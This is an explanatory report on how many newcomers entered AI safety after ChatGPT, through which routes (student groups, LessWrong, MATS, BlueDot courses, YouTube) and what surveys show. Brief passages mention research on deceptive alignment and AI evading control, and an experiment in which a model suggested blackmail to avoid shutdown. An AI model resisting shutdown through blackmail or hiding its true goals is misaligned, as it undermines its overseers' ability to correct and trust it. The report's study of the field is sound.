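# Newcomers to AI safety since ChatGPT: how many came, how they found the field and who they are

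## How people entered AI safety before ChatGPT, and what changed in 2023

AI safety is research, policy and related work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The work includes testing whether language models will deceive their users and drafting rules for the companies that build such models. Until late 2022, very few people did this work for a living, and many of them had found it through a small set of websites, books and student societies. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI risk became mainstream news within months, and the organisations that train and hire people for AI safety began to report far more applicants.

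It is harder to establish how many newcomers came, how they found the field and who they are. Most of the figures come from training programmes and their funders, who count different things and have an interest in showing that their work matters. An *entrant*, or newcomer, is a person who takes a first practical step into AI safety, such as applying for a course, a fellowship or a job. Someone who has only read about AI risk is not an entrant. A person's *first exposure* to AI risk may have little to do with the *main influence* on their career. For example, a student can hear about AI risk on a podcast, forget it, and apply for a course two years later because a friend did. An *entry route* is the whole chain of events from first hearing of AI risk to working on it.

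### A field of about 400 people

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) estimated that the field had about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) followed in January 2023, written for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. It also estimated a total of about 400, measured in full-time equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

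The agreement between Hilton's estimate and McAleese's count is weaker support than it looks, because Hilton used McAleese's count as one of three inputs. With small changes of category, that count gave 267 technical staff and 81 in governance and strategy. Staff lists in AI Watch, a database of organisations, gave 196 and 151. An older estimate by Gavin Leech, which Hilton adapted, included relevant academic work and gave 580 and 100. Hilton's estimate is the geometric mean of the three, a little over 300 technical staff and a little over 100 others. The highest technical figure is nearly three times the lowest, so the estimate depends a good deal on who counts as working on the problem.

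Hilton left out AI ethics work on other harms and everyone who was still building skills for a safety job. The second exclusion removes most entrants. The 400 are the people newcomers hoped to join, and nobody has a comparable count of how many were trying. Hilton guessed that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, but the interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so that figure is very uncertain. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) has since estimated the field at about 1,100 FTE.

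### Essays, student groups and a few academic labs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, had argued since the 2000s that a machine smarter than people would be extremely hard to control, and many early entrants came across the argument in his essays on the forum LessWrong. Others came through his *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long work of fan fiction whose hero tries to reason like a scientist. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, read it at 14 and found LessWrong through it. Ryan Kidd also read it in high school, but did not expect human-level AI any time soon until he came across the idea again around 2020. Kidd now directs MATS, a research fellowship that pairs entrants with AI safety mentors.

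Both told their stories to Bergal (2026) for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, on the team that funds field-building, which means organised efforts to recruit and train people for a field. Bergal chose people whose work seemed to have high impact, and warned that the selection was somewhat cherry-picked. Their own words on what had mattered most appear alongside AI-written summaries of their careers. The stories show that a route into the field existed, but not how many people took it, or how many started and gave up.

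Books also appear in these stories. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument about uncontrollable machines at book length. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) discussed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a threat to humanity's survival. Kidd says *The Precipice* convinced him to work on AI immediately.

Such books often reached students through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good. EA was an early source of the field's staff and money, and its student groups first introduced many entrants to others who took the subject seriously. Kidd helped run the group at the University of Queensland while doing a physics PhD, and moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI. When Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, arrived at Harvard, it had no formal AI safety society, only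 seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. When Coefficient Giving asked people in and around the field in 2023 what had shaped their careers, university groups were the most common answer.

Personal contact also helped people enter the field. Nanda says that when he had a call with 80,000 Hours, in the second of his three years at Cambridge, he expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as weird and vague. The adviser told him to stop waiting for certainty and gather information, then introduced him to people who did the work. He already knew some of them but had not had the nerve to write to them. Chance meetings could matter as much as these calls. Adam Kaufman, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation with its head, Buck Shlegeris, in a hot tub at a student retreat. The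 field had only a few hundred people, so a student at the right retreat could meet several possible employers in a weekend.

Universities offered a few openings, but students elsewhere had little choice of supervisors in AI safety. Nanda interned at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, as well as at DeepMind. At Cambridge, David Krueger was setting up a group on deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, gave him $200,000 for computing, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's list of past grants. The same team recommended both funds' grants.

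### Courses, fellowships and grants

By 2022 three kinds of programme had grown up to carry people from interest to employment.

Introductory courses teach the main arguments about AI risk and the main lines of research. The best-known ones are free and online, and are run by BlueDot Impact, a non-profit whose programme used to be called AI Safety Fundamentals. Participants join a cohort and spend 25 to 40 hours on the course, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. They don't need a supervisor, and those who study part-time can keep working or continue their degree.

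A research fellowship is a much bigger commitment. The entrant works for weeks or months on a real project under an experienced researcher, often away from home. MATS began as SERI MATS, run by Stanford students. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) describes it as an eight-week programme that pairs promising researchers with mentors. The fund gave it $316,000 in June 2022. Kidd went through the pilot, which started with an online reading group, followed by a research phase in Berkeley. Fellows leave with some research to show and a mentor who can vouch for it.

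A career-transition grant pays a person's living costs while they study or do independent research, so they can leave a job or put off finding one. The Long-Term Future Fund made many of these grants in 2022. BlueDot Impact now offers them too, in amounts from $20,000 to $200,000.

People often take an introductory course, a grant and a research programme in that order. *Reflections on my 5-month AI alignment upskilling grant* is an account of this path by a software engineer with three to four years' experience and almost no background in machine learning. The engineer took an introductory course with a discussion group, won a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, spent five months studying mathematics, machine learning and alignment, and was then invited to do two months of research at SERI MATS in Berkeley. Replying to a reader, the engineer thought the discussions had been a key part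 of this progress, but said there was no way to be sure without knowing what would have happened otherwise, a weakness shared by every testimonial about a programme.

People don't always follow this order, and rejection is common. Kidd took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and then failed to get into two research institutes before SERI MATS accepted him. Others skip the course.

### Marius Hobbhahn, 2015 to 2023

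One of the skippers was Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception. His route into the field is unusually well documented, because a grant record and a CV support the account he gave Bergal.

In 2015, someone handed Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week as a cognitive science student at university in Tübingen. His CV shows a second bachelor's degree, in computer science, from 2016 and a master's in machine learning from 2018. A doctorate followed in 2020, on Bayesian machine learning, as he told the Tübingen AI Center for *Meet our Alumnus*. He chose the machine learning degrees to prepare for AI safety work, but nobody paid him to do any for seven years after he got the book. By his own account, he stayed interested because he knew people who already took the problem seriously and nudged him towards it.

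In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund awarded Marius Hobbhahn $30,103 for nine months of safety research alongside his PhD. The grant record, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, gives two reasons: his posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, and his place in a highly selective German scholarship programme. So the funders were judging work he had already done in public and unpaid. Hobbhahn says the grant meant "there was no excuse anymore". It settled his worries about whether the move was financially responsible and showed him that somebody thought he was worth taking a chance on.

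He then paused the PhD and joined SERI MATS in early 2023, where Evan Hubinger mentored him and he found his first colleagues. He worked on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its designers' goals but does not, and came to think it was the biggest problem in the field and that nobody was building tests for it. Hubinger and others in the San Francisco Bay Area encouraged him to start an organisation even though it might well fail, and donors within AI safety provided the starting funds. Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch on 29 May 2023. That autumn, when he was 27, Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?* profiled him on his way to the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

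Hobbhahn is not typical, since few entrants found an organisation, but his case clearly shows that a person's first exposure to the field can differ from their main influence. The book came first, but when Bergal asked what had mattered most, he talked about people, the grant and MATS, and said that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". News about ChatGPT did not bring him in either, since he had his grant five months before it came out.

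### November 2022 to May 2023

ChatGPT made AI familiar to a huge public, but it did not by itself introduce people to the arguments that those in AI safety cared about. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free research preview, meant to gather feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. It was released on 30 November 2022 and passed a million users in less than a week, according to the BBC's *ChatGPT*. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) credits it with setting records as the fastest-growing technology product in history. The worries in the BBC article were about jobs, disinformation, copyright and privacy. The article came closest to discussing a machine out of human control when the BBC asked the chatbot about HAL, the malevolent computer in the film *2001*.

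Those arguments reached the news in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported that it scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom 10%. Even people who knew nothing about machine learning could understand what this improvement meant.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated eight days later. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. By 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*).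 The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Its notes cite new papers on language models as well as *Superintelligence*, the book that first got Hobbhahn interested in AI safety.

Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short. In an article for *Time* at the end of March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he wrote that everyone would die if development continued. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers discussed a copy of the article, one was pleased that it had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was alarmed that such a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes on countries that allowed powerful AI to be built. Until then, people had usually come across Yudkowsky's case through LessWrong or through someone who knew the site.

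On 1 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton confirmed that he had left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. His research on neural networks underlies current AI systems, so he was hard to dismiss as an outsider or an enthusiast. He had believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer thought so.

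The last of these events came on 30 May, the day after Apollo's launch, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. A student who might have struggled six months earlier to explain to a parent or supervisor why they wanted to work on extinction risk from AI could now point to a statement signed by the industry's leaders.

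Someone who applied for a course in June 2023 might have been moved by using ChatGPT, by reading about Hinton, or by a friend in a student group who had been making the same case for years. The programmes were also changing. MATS was less than two years old, and a new fellowship brings in applications even when interest in the field hasn't grown. Application totals can't separate these causes.

Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more of the people now doing important work in AI safety came in through effective altruism, and that it is now more common to encounter the field directly. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* credits some of the field's growth to advanced language models but doubts that it would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment and training. Coefficient Giving funds such work and 80,000 Hours does it, so neither is neutral. The two opinions are compatible,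 because someone who first heard of AI risk on the evening news in May 2023 still had to find a course, a mentor and some money. Did the events of those six months change who enters AI safety and by what route, or only how many people apply?

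## The view that news, podcasts and video have opened new routes

Some people in AI safety think that those months changed how people find the field as well as how many come. Someone who once had to come across LessWrong or meet the right student can now hear about AI risk from a newspaper, a podcast or a YouTube video and sign up for a course the same evening. They argue that capable chatbots made the risk concrete, because anyone could use one and see how much better the next one was. They also argue that news and video then brought the case for AI risk to people who would never have read a long forum essay, and that free online courses gave those people a way to study it.

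People who hold this view often present it as a criticism of their own movement. Bella wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (*Bella's Quick takes*) that effective altruists had "overall underreacted to shifts in the landscape of where people get ideas". The movement grew up in the early 2010s, when people used the internet differently, and Bella thought its calm, dry style was now a poor way to get attention.

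Jeffrey Ladish came to a similar conclusion while working in research. He left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems can evade human control. A couple of years later, he decided that there was plenty of such research but too few people explaining it. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described him telling a gathering of video makers in Berkeley that the field's technical vocabulary meant nothing to outsiders. He had learned to tell strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", after which they usually wanted to hear more. In the same article, Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, described a "massive awareness gap with the public" and said that people now get much of their information from online creators.

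Ladish and Miotti mainly want the public to understand the risk, which is different from claiming that the same videos and articles lead people to work on it. Bergal's opinion that people now more often encounter the field directly comes closer to that claim.

### LessWrong in the spring of 2023

The clearest sign that mass media sent people towards AI safety comes from LessWrong, a forum where many earlier entrants had started. On 4 April 2023, about a week after *Time* published Yudkowsky's article, a moderator who writes as Raemon announced stricter rules in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023). The post described an influx of users who seemed to have come more out of "interest in discussing AI" than out of attachment to the forum's standards of argument. Raemon thought this had been happening for a few years but had become much more extreme in the previous few months. The site's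 analytics showed that traffic had doubled in a year.

Those standards were demanding. LessWrong's members, who call themselves rationalists, try to reason carefully about hard questions, for example by treating beliefs as probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in. The moderators expected people to have absorbed the principles in the Sequences, a collection of Yudkowsky's early essays. The site's core readings ran to more than half a million words.

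Ruby, another moderator, attributed the influx to AI's much higher profile. LessWrong ranked well in search results, and many other sites linked to it. Ruby also saw a change in who arrived. When the site was obscure, people tended to find it through related blogs or AI research, so they were likely to fit in. People who came because AI was in the news had not been selected in this way.

But not all of the new activity came from potential recruits. Some long-standing members were posting for the first time because the subject now felt urgent. Other people had joined the forum to disagree, and were unlikely to apply for a safety fellowship. Since the *Time* article, some of them had called the members doomsday cultists. Raemon thought this was a fairly reasonable first reaction to an extreme-sounding claim, but had heard it too many times.

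According to the announcement, two changes would take effect within a day or so. Users would need a little karma, the points members earn when others vote for what they write, before they could vote. Comments from new users would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. Raemon also suggested a default limit of one comment a day and one post a week. Ruby was trying to decide what standard to set, using a scale from 0 for spam to 7 for the work of the very best researchers. The moderators had been accepting anything from level 2 up, which meant it was fairly well written or at least earnest. Ruby now wanted a minimum between 2.5 and 4, and level 4 excluded beginners' questions.

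By May, a moderator was reading every new user's first post or comment before it appeared. Ruby's *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023) introduced a public page that displayed rejected posts and comments, usually with a reason, so that members could check the moderators' judgment. One of the standard reasons was "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", and the accompanying message suggested reading more of the existing material.

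Those who got through faced automatic limits, which the moderators explained in *Should Rational Animations invite viewers to read content on LessWrong?* (2023), a discussion started by the maker of a YouTube channel. New users could write three comments a day and two posts a week until they reached 5 karma. At −1 karma the limit fell to one comment a day and one post a week, at −15 to one comment every three days, and at −30 to one post a fortnight. The site then had about 2,000 logged-in users a day and was gaining 20 to 100 new ones. The moderators doubted that the limits would cope with a very large influx. They also no longer trusted entrance tests, because any automated test would now mostly check whether the applicant knew how to use a chatbot.

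The best-documented arrival of people through the mass media ended with LessWrong, the old entry point, becoming harder to use. It did not become an easy way in for people who would never have read a long forum essay. Raemon's advice to a newcomer whose post on AI had fallen short was to do about 16 hours of background reading, think hard about one question for four more, and then write something new. Ruby disliked the idea of shutting beginners out completely, though, and the moderators sent many of them to special threads for introductory questions.

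### AI posts before ChatGPT

Posts about AI had begun to dominate LessWrong a year earlier. In 2021, none of the site's main topics accounted for more than 30% of posts. In April 2022 the number of posts about AI rose sharply while most other topics stayed level, and soon the front page was often almost entirely about AI. Some readers disliked this. One said there was so much to read that they read almost none of it, and another hid the topic because it caused them severe anxiety.

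ChatGPT's release was still more than seven months away, so the moderators gave other explanations. Yudkowsky had published a despairing essay about humanity's chances that April, followed by a long list of reasons to expect disaster. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out around the same time. Training programmes such as SERI MATS had also started to produce people who worked on AI safety full-time and wrote about it.

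The idea that capable AI made the risk concrete could still be right, but it is now harder to test. PaLM and DALL-E 2 may have made the risk concrete for LessWrong's readers before ChatGPT did so for everyone else. But Yudkowsky's essays and the training programmes, which belong to the older route, would also explain the 2022 rise in posts, and nobody surveyed the people posting to find out what had prompted them. The figures for the two years also measure different things. Existing members could have written most of the extra posts in 2022, whereas the moderators in 2023 were dealing with new accounts. The arrival of outsiders in 2023 is well established, but the evidence that ChatGPT helped bring them is mainly the timing, and interest among insiders was already rising when it came out.

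### Audiences in the millions

Video about AI risk also predates ChatGPT. By 2025, Rob Miles had been making videos for about ten years. His channel covers technical ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. In March 2024, he had 145,000 subscribers and his most popular video had about 600,000 views, according to the podcast episode *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)* (2024). Established funders helped pay for his work, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave him roughly $300,000 over three years. MATS has advertised on his channels, and a 2021 survey of how people came to AI safety drew many of its respondents from his audience.

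More recent videos have reached far more people. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) described a new video programme whose aims included raising the status of ideas about AI risk, getting people to act and "causing career changes". The programme launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, on 9 July 2025. The channel's first long video told the story of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The video had nearly two million views after a week, 5.1 million by the time of the review that September and 8.9 million by the end of the year. By then, people had spent about 1.4 million hours watching it, nearly four times as long as they spent on the whole 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024.

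In the launch discussion, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* (2025), the team explained that it chose a story because a video on why AI might threaten humanity's existence would probably depend more on viewers already trusting the presenter. One reader had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions needs more trust than an argument whose assumptions are stated openly. The second video, released on 2 October 2025, was about a real event, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It had passed three million views by March 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), and the team was working on a third, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

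Other groups pay creators who already have an audience. ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

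There are now fellowships for video creators. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* proposed to pay twenty people for three months of full-time, in-person work, and called the plan "attention arbitrage" because a dollar spent on such videos buys about two hours of viewing. The Frame Fellowship, which organised the event where Ladish spoke, asked experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society for eight weeks. Most of its dozen or so fellows were new to the language of AI safety. One fellow, Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and has lived mostly in London, said that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". About 70% of her TikTok audience are women, and her posts about AI are mainly about work and jobs.

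View counts don't show how many people entered the field, and they are a poor measure of how many took in the argument. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the company's paper, and it went on to get 10 million views. Hank Green, who presented the *SciShow* episode, said he personally leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that the public still ranked extinction lowest among possible worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships.

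Many of these videos do not try to recruit people into AI safety. In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI asks visitors to help get the development of superintelligence prohibited. A viewer who writes to a politician has done what ControlAI wanted but has not entered the field. Oganah and the other Frame fellows are more plausibly entrants because they applied for and joined a fellowship, but nothing suggests that a video led them to it.

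### From viewer to entrant

Creators tell interested viewers about courses. In *Interview w/ Rob Miles*, Miles recommended AI Safety Fundamentals, the course now run by BlueDot Impact, along with an organisation that helped people start careers in the field and a directory of other training. BlueDot's growth is consistent with viewers following such recommendations, but does not show how many did.

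In 2021 the maker of Rational Animations, a channel of animated films, promised never to advertise the forum LessWrong to his viewers, because he feared that an influx of them would make it like Reddit. In May 2023 he asked the forum whether he should change his mind, in a post titled *Should Rational Animations invite viewers to read content on LessWrong?* He asked partly because Open Philanthropy, his main funder, had discussed with him how a video could lead viewers to further reading. He wanted a clear majority in favour before he did anything. After hearing the moderators' worries, he said that links to the AI Safety Fundamentals courses should achieve much the same for the time being.

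The discussion also produced a rare estimate of how many viewers take even a small step. Forecasters on Manifold, a prediction market, expected a video with a million views and a strong appeal to join LessWrong to bring in 679 new accounts, or about one for every 1,500 views. The Rational Animations creator considered this an upper bound because the forecast was conditional on very aggressive publicity. The experiment had not taken place, and opening an account is much easier than completing a course application.

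80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsored segments in other people's YouTube videos. The campaigns generally met their targets, and newsletter subscribers doubled from about 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. But after analysing the results in 2025, 80,000 Hours concluded that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising people cheaply enough. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

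This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a bigger audience means more good entrants, but it does not settle the question for video in general. A short sponsored message within someone else's programme differs greatly from half an hour on AI risk, and 80,000 Hours moved its effort into making its own content, starting with video. It does not yet know whether that works better. At the end of 2025 its video team had no good data on who was watching or whether they did anything differently afterwards. It guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, so the same audience could be a major source of entrants or a negligible one.

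The best evidence of viewers going on to work in AI safety is for Rob Miles's videos. For Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. All of them named Miles first, which surprised him because other channels had many more views, and three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. The sample was not random and the question was about favourite creators, so three in 50 is not an estimate of the share of people in the field who came from YouTube. A fellow creator objected that people think of Miles first because he was the first. If so, he is also a poor guide to what newer channels can do. His viewers chose to watch technical explanations on a fairly small channel, much as LessWrong's early readers chose to read long essays.

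Those three people's stories are second-hand. It is hard to find detailed accounts from 2025 or 2026 by people who say that a video, podcast, book or news story brought them into the field. Accounts of other routes are easier to find. *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* (2025), whose writer became operations director of MATS in June 2025 after a late career change, describes building new relationships and being open to chance. Cameron Holmes, who left a job managing software products in finance to join MATS in January 2025, first came across effective altruism around 2015, when he began giving to charities it recommended.

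Both of them work for a training programme. People who write up their careers on the Effective Altruism Forum are likely to have some connection with effective altruism already, and someone who came from YouTube and never joined that community would have less reason to post there. It may also be too early for such stories. Marius Hobbhahn got his first grant seven years after he was given *Superintelligence*, while anyone who first heard of AI risk from the *AI 2027* video did so less than a year and a half ago.

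## The view that people and programmes still bring entrants in

Bergal makes the fullest case for the older routes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Even so, Bergal lists content, such as books and videos, first among the things that tend to change people's careers, naming Rob Miles alongside Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and asks for more videos and articles that could reach new audiences. The disagreement is about what happens once someone is interested. Bergal suspects that people who follow AI risk online often do so in an abstract, detached way, and that a course, workshop or retreat makes them seriously consider changing career. Bergal calls this speculation, generalised from anecdotes.

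Bergal also thinks programmes and events are a safer bet than content. A few books and essays have influenced many people, but most people who write or make videos will probably reach very few. A workshop can do a lot of good without being exceptional, partly because it lets a newcomer talk to someone who already works in the field.

This reasoning relies on what field-builders call the multiplier effect. If you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life, you almost double what you would have achieved through your own career. The argument fails if career choices are too haphazard for anyone to influence, so Bergal needs evidence that deliberate efforts do change them. A lot of money depends on the answer, since Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

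### People who already had the idea

Several of the people Bergal interviewed had worried about AI long before they met anyone who worked on it. Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he had no idea that anybody was working on the problem. He met people at Harvard who were, and they led him to a small retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022, where someone offered him a job teaching at a machine learning bootcamp. He had expected to stay in the area for three days but stayed for six weeks. He then did an internship at Redwood Research, and after that took a job at Coefficient Giving.

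Catherine Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university by searching the internet for career advice. Brewer became interested in AI safety through friends in Oxford's effective altruism group, after a lot of arguing with them. Someone in the group then told Brewer to apply for a summer fellowship. Brewer estimates that without the Oxford friends, it would perhaps have taken only about six months longer to start taking AI safety seriously.

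Aric Floyd, who presents the 80,000 Hours YouTube channel AI in Context, came into AI safety through other people. A friend found an online student conference in 2020, organisers he knew from Stanford asked him to help with groups at MIT, and in 2022 he attended Icecone, a workshop on AI risk that persuaded him to act on it. 80,000 Hours brought him into its video work because a colleague had taught with him and he had acted in film and television. He said that direct approaches from people already well established in the community had mattered most.

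In all three stories, the person started with an idea or an internet search and other people then helped them turn it into a job, as one would expect if Bergal's argument is right. But Bergal chose the interviewees, and two of these three now work at Coefficient Giving.

### What 329 people named in 2023

The funder's survey is better evidence than the interviews. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to, following a similar survey in 2020. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path. Respondents wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and some were as personal as "my partner". Staff sorted the answers into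 categories by hand, which Bergal admits was somewhat subjective.

These are some of the most common answers, along with two training programmes from the bottom of the list:

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
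| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals (online) | 5 | 2% |

Overall, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

No podcast, video channel or news outlet has its own row in the published table, but some people may still have named one. The smallest rows have five people, so the table would leave out a YouTube channel named by four people or a dozen newspapers named once each. 80,000 Hours has a single row for its website, podcast, job board and advisers, and some of the 66 people in that row may have meant the podcast.

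The categories also make student groups look more important relative to reading, because "University group" combines groups at every university while each writer has a separate row. The rows for Yudkowsky, the philosophers MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom and Ord, the blogger Scott Alexander and the blog *Cold Takes* add up to 106 mentions. Some people must have named two or three of these writers, so the number of readers is lower than that, but reading may well have mattered about as much as student groups did. They read mostly books and long essays, the media of the older route. The survey is therefore good evidence that neither news nor video had brought in many of these people, and weaker evidence that personal contact did more than reading.

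Few people named a course or fellowship in their answers. MATS was still new in the years most people were describing, but the online AI Safety Fundamentals course offered hundreds of places in 2022 alone, and only five people named it. Others may have taken the course through a student group, as Adam Kaufman did at Harvard, and named the group instead.

### Who was asking, and whom they asked

The team ran the survey partly to find out what its own grants had achieved. Respondents knew who was asking, and Bergal accepts that this may have made them think of the funder's projects. Fourteen people named Open Philanthropy itself. Some respondents may also have hoped for another grant. The team tries to correct for these effects when it uses the data, but the published table gives uncorrected counts.

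An 80,000 Hours article argues that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without recruitment and training. It cites the same survey, giving the figure as over 60%. The article adds little independent support because Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, which came second in the survey, and Bergal commented on drafts.

The funder's presence could easily have raised the 60% figure, but it is less likely to explain the gap between 82 people for university groups and fewer than five for any one newspaper or channel. The way the team found its respondents is a more serious problem. Bergal says the search was ad hoc and went partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. Organisations that support student groups will suggest a lot of former members of those groups. They might not know of someone who read about Hinton in a newspaper, taught themselves machine learning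 and got a job at an AI company.

Everyone in the sample had also either entered the field or looked likely to. Such a sample can show what successful people remember, but it leaves out students who went to a few meetings and lost interest, or who read *Superintelligence* and chose another career. University groups could have come top because they are unusually good at turning members into entrants, or because most people in the field went to a university that had one. Finding out which would mean following a group's members from the start, including the ones who leave.

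The survey's date matters most for judging whether routes have changed. Bergal says that the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022 and warns against treating them as current. People who first worried about AI because of ChatGPT had at most a year before the survey to act on that worry and come to the funder's attention. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came in the same year as the survey. The survey therefore describes the older routes well but can't show whether the events of 2023 opened new ones. Bergal believes that groups, programmes and events are still very important, and repeating the question in 2026 would test that.

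### BlueDot's 2022 course

Comparing what people were doing before and after a course is more reliable than asking them to remember what influenced them. BlueDot Impact did this for the 2022 run of its alignment course, which received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. Staff judged from CVs and application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. Two years later, they searched people's LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts for signs of safety work, and sent alumni a survey in January 2024. They found 123 people working on AI safety more or less full-time, 105 more than at the start.

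BlueDot checked the application forms of all 105 people and found that 85 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had planned to do something else or had no career plans. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, though in its conclusion it counts all 20. For the 85, it claims only that the course helped them find useful roles sooner and do better in them.

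This supports Bergal's view in two ways. The 85 had a motive to work in AI safety but no job in it, and by 2024 they had jobs in it, as one would expect if programmes turn interest into careers. If BlueDot is right about the 20, a short online course can also change the direction of a career as well as speed it up. The course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20, which is about half the smallest career-transition grant BlueDot now offers.

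But four-fifths of those who entered the field wanted to do so before they applied to the course. Their interest could have come from a friend, a student group, an essay or one of Rob Miles's videos, so the course's success doesn't count against the view that media bring people in.

It is also unclear how many of the 85 would have found jobs anyway. BlueDot turned away 108 applicants, whose careers would make a useful comparison, although they would probably do somewhat worse if BlueDot had picked the stronger candidates. BlueDot also had "no idea" in 2022 who was doing the reading or attending each session, so some of the 123 may have learned very little from the course.

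Even the figure of 20 depends on guessing what people would have done without the course. Someone with no career plan in January 2022 saw ChatGPT come out that November and heard about extinction risk on the news the following spring. Some of the 20 might have gone into AI safety because of that, even without a course, in which case BlueDot's estimate is too high. It could also be too low, since tentative plans often come to nothing and some of the 85 might have given up without the course.

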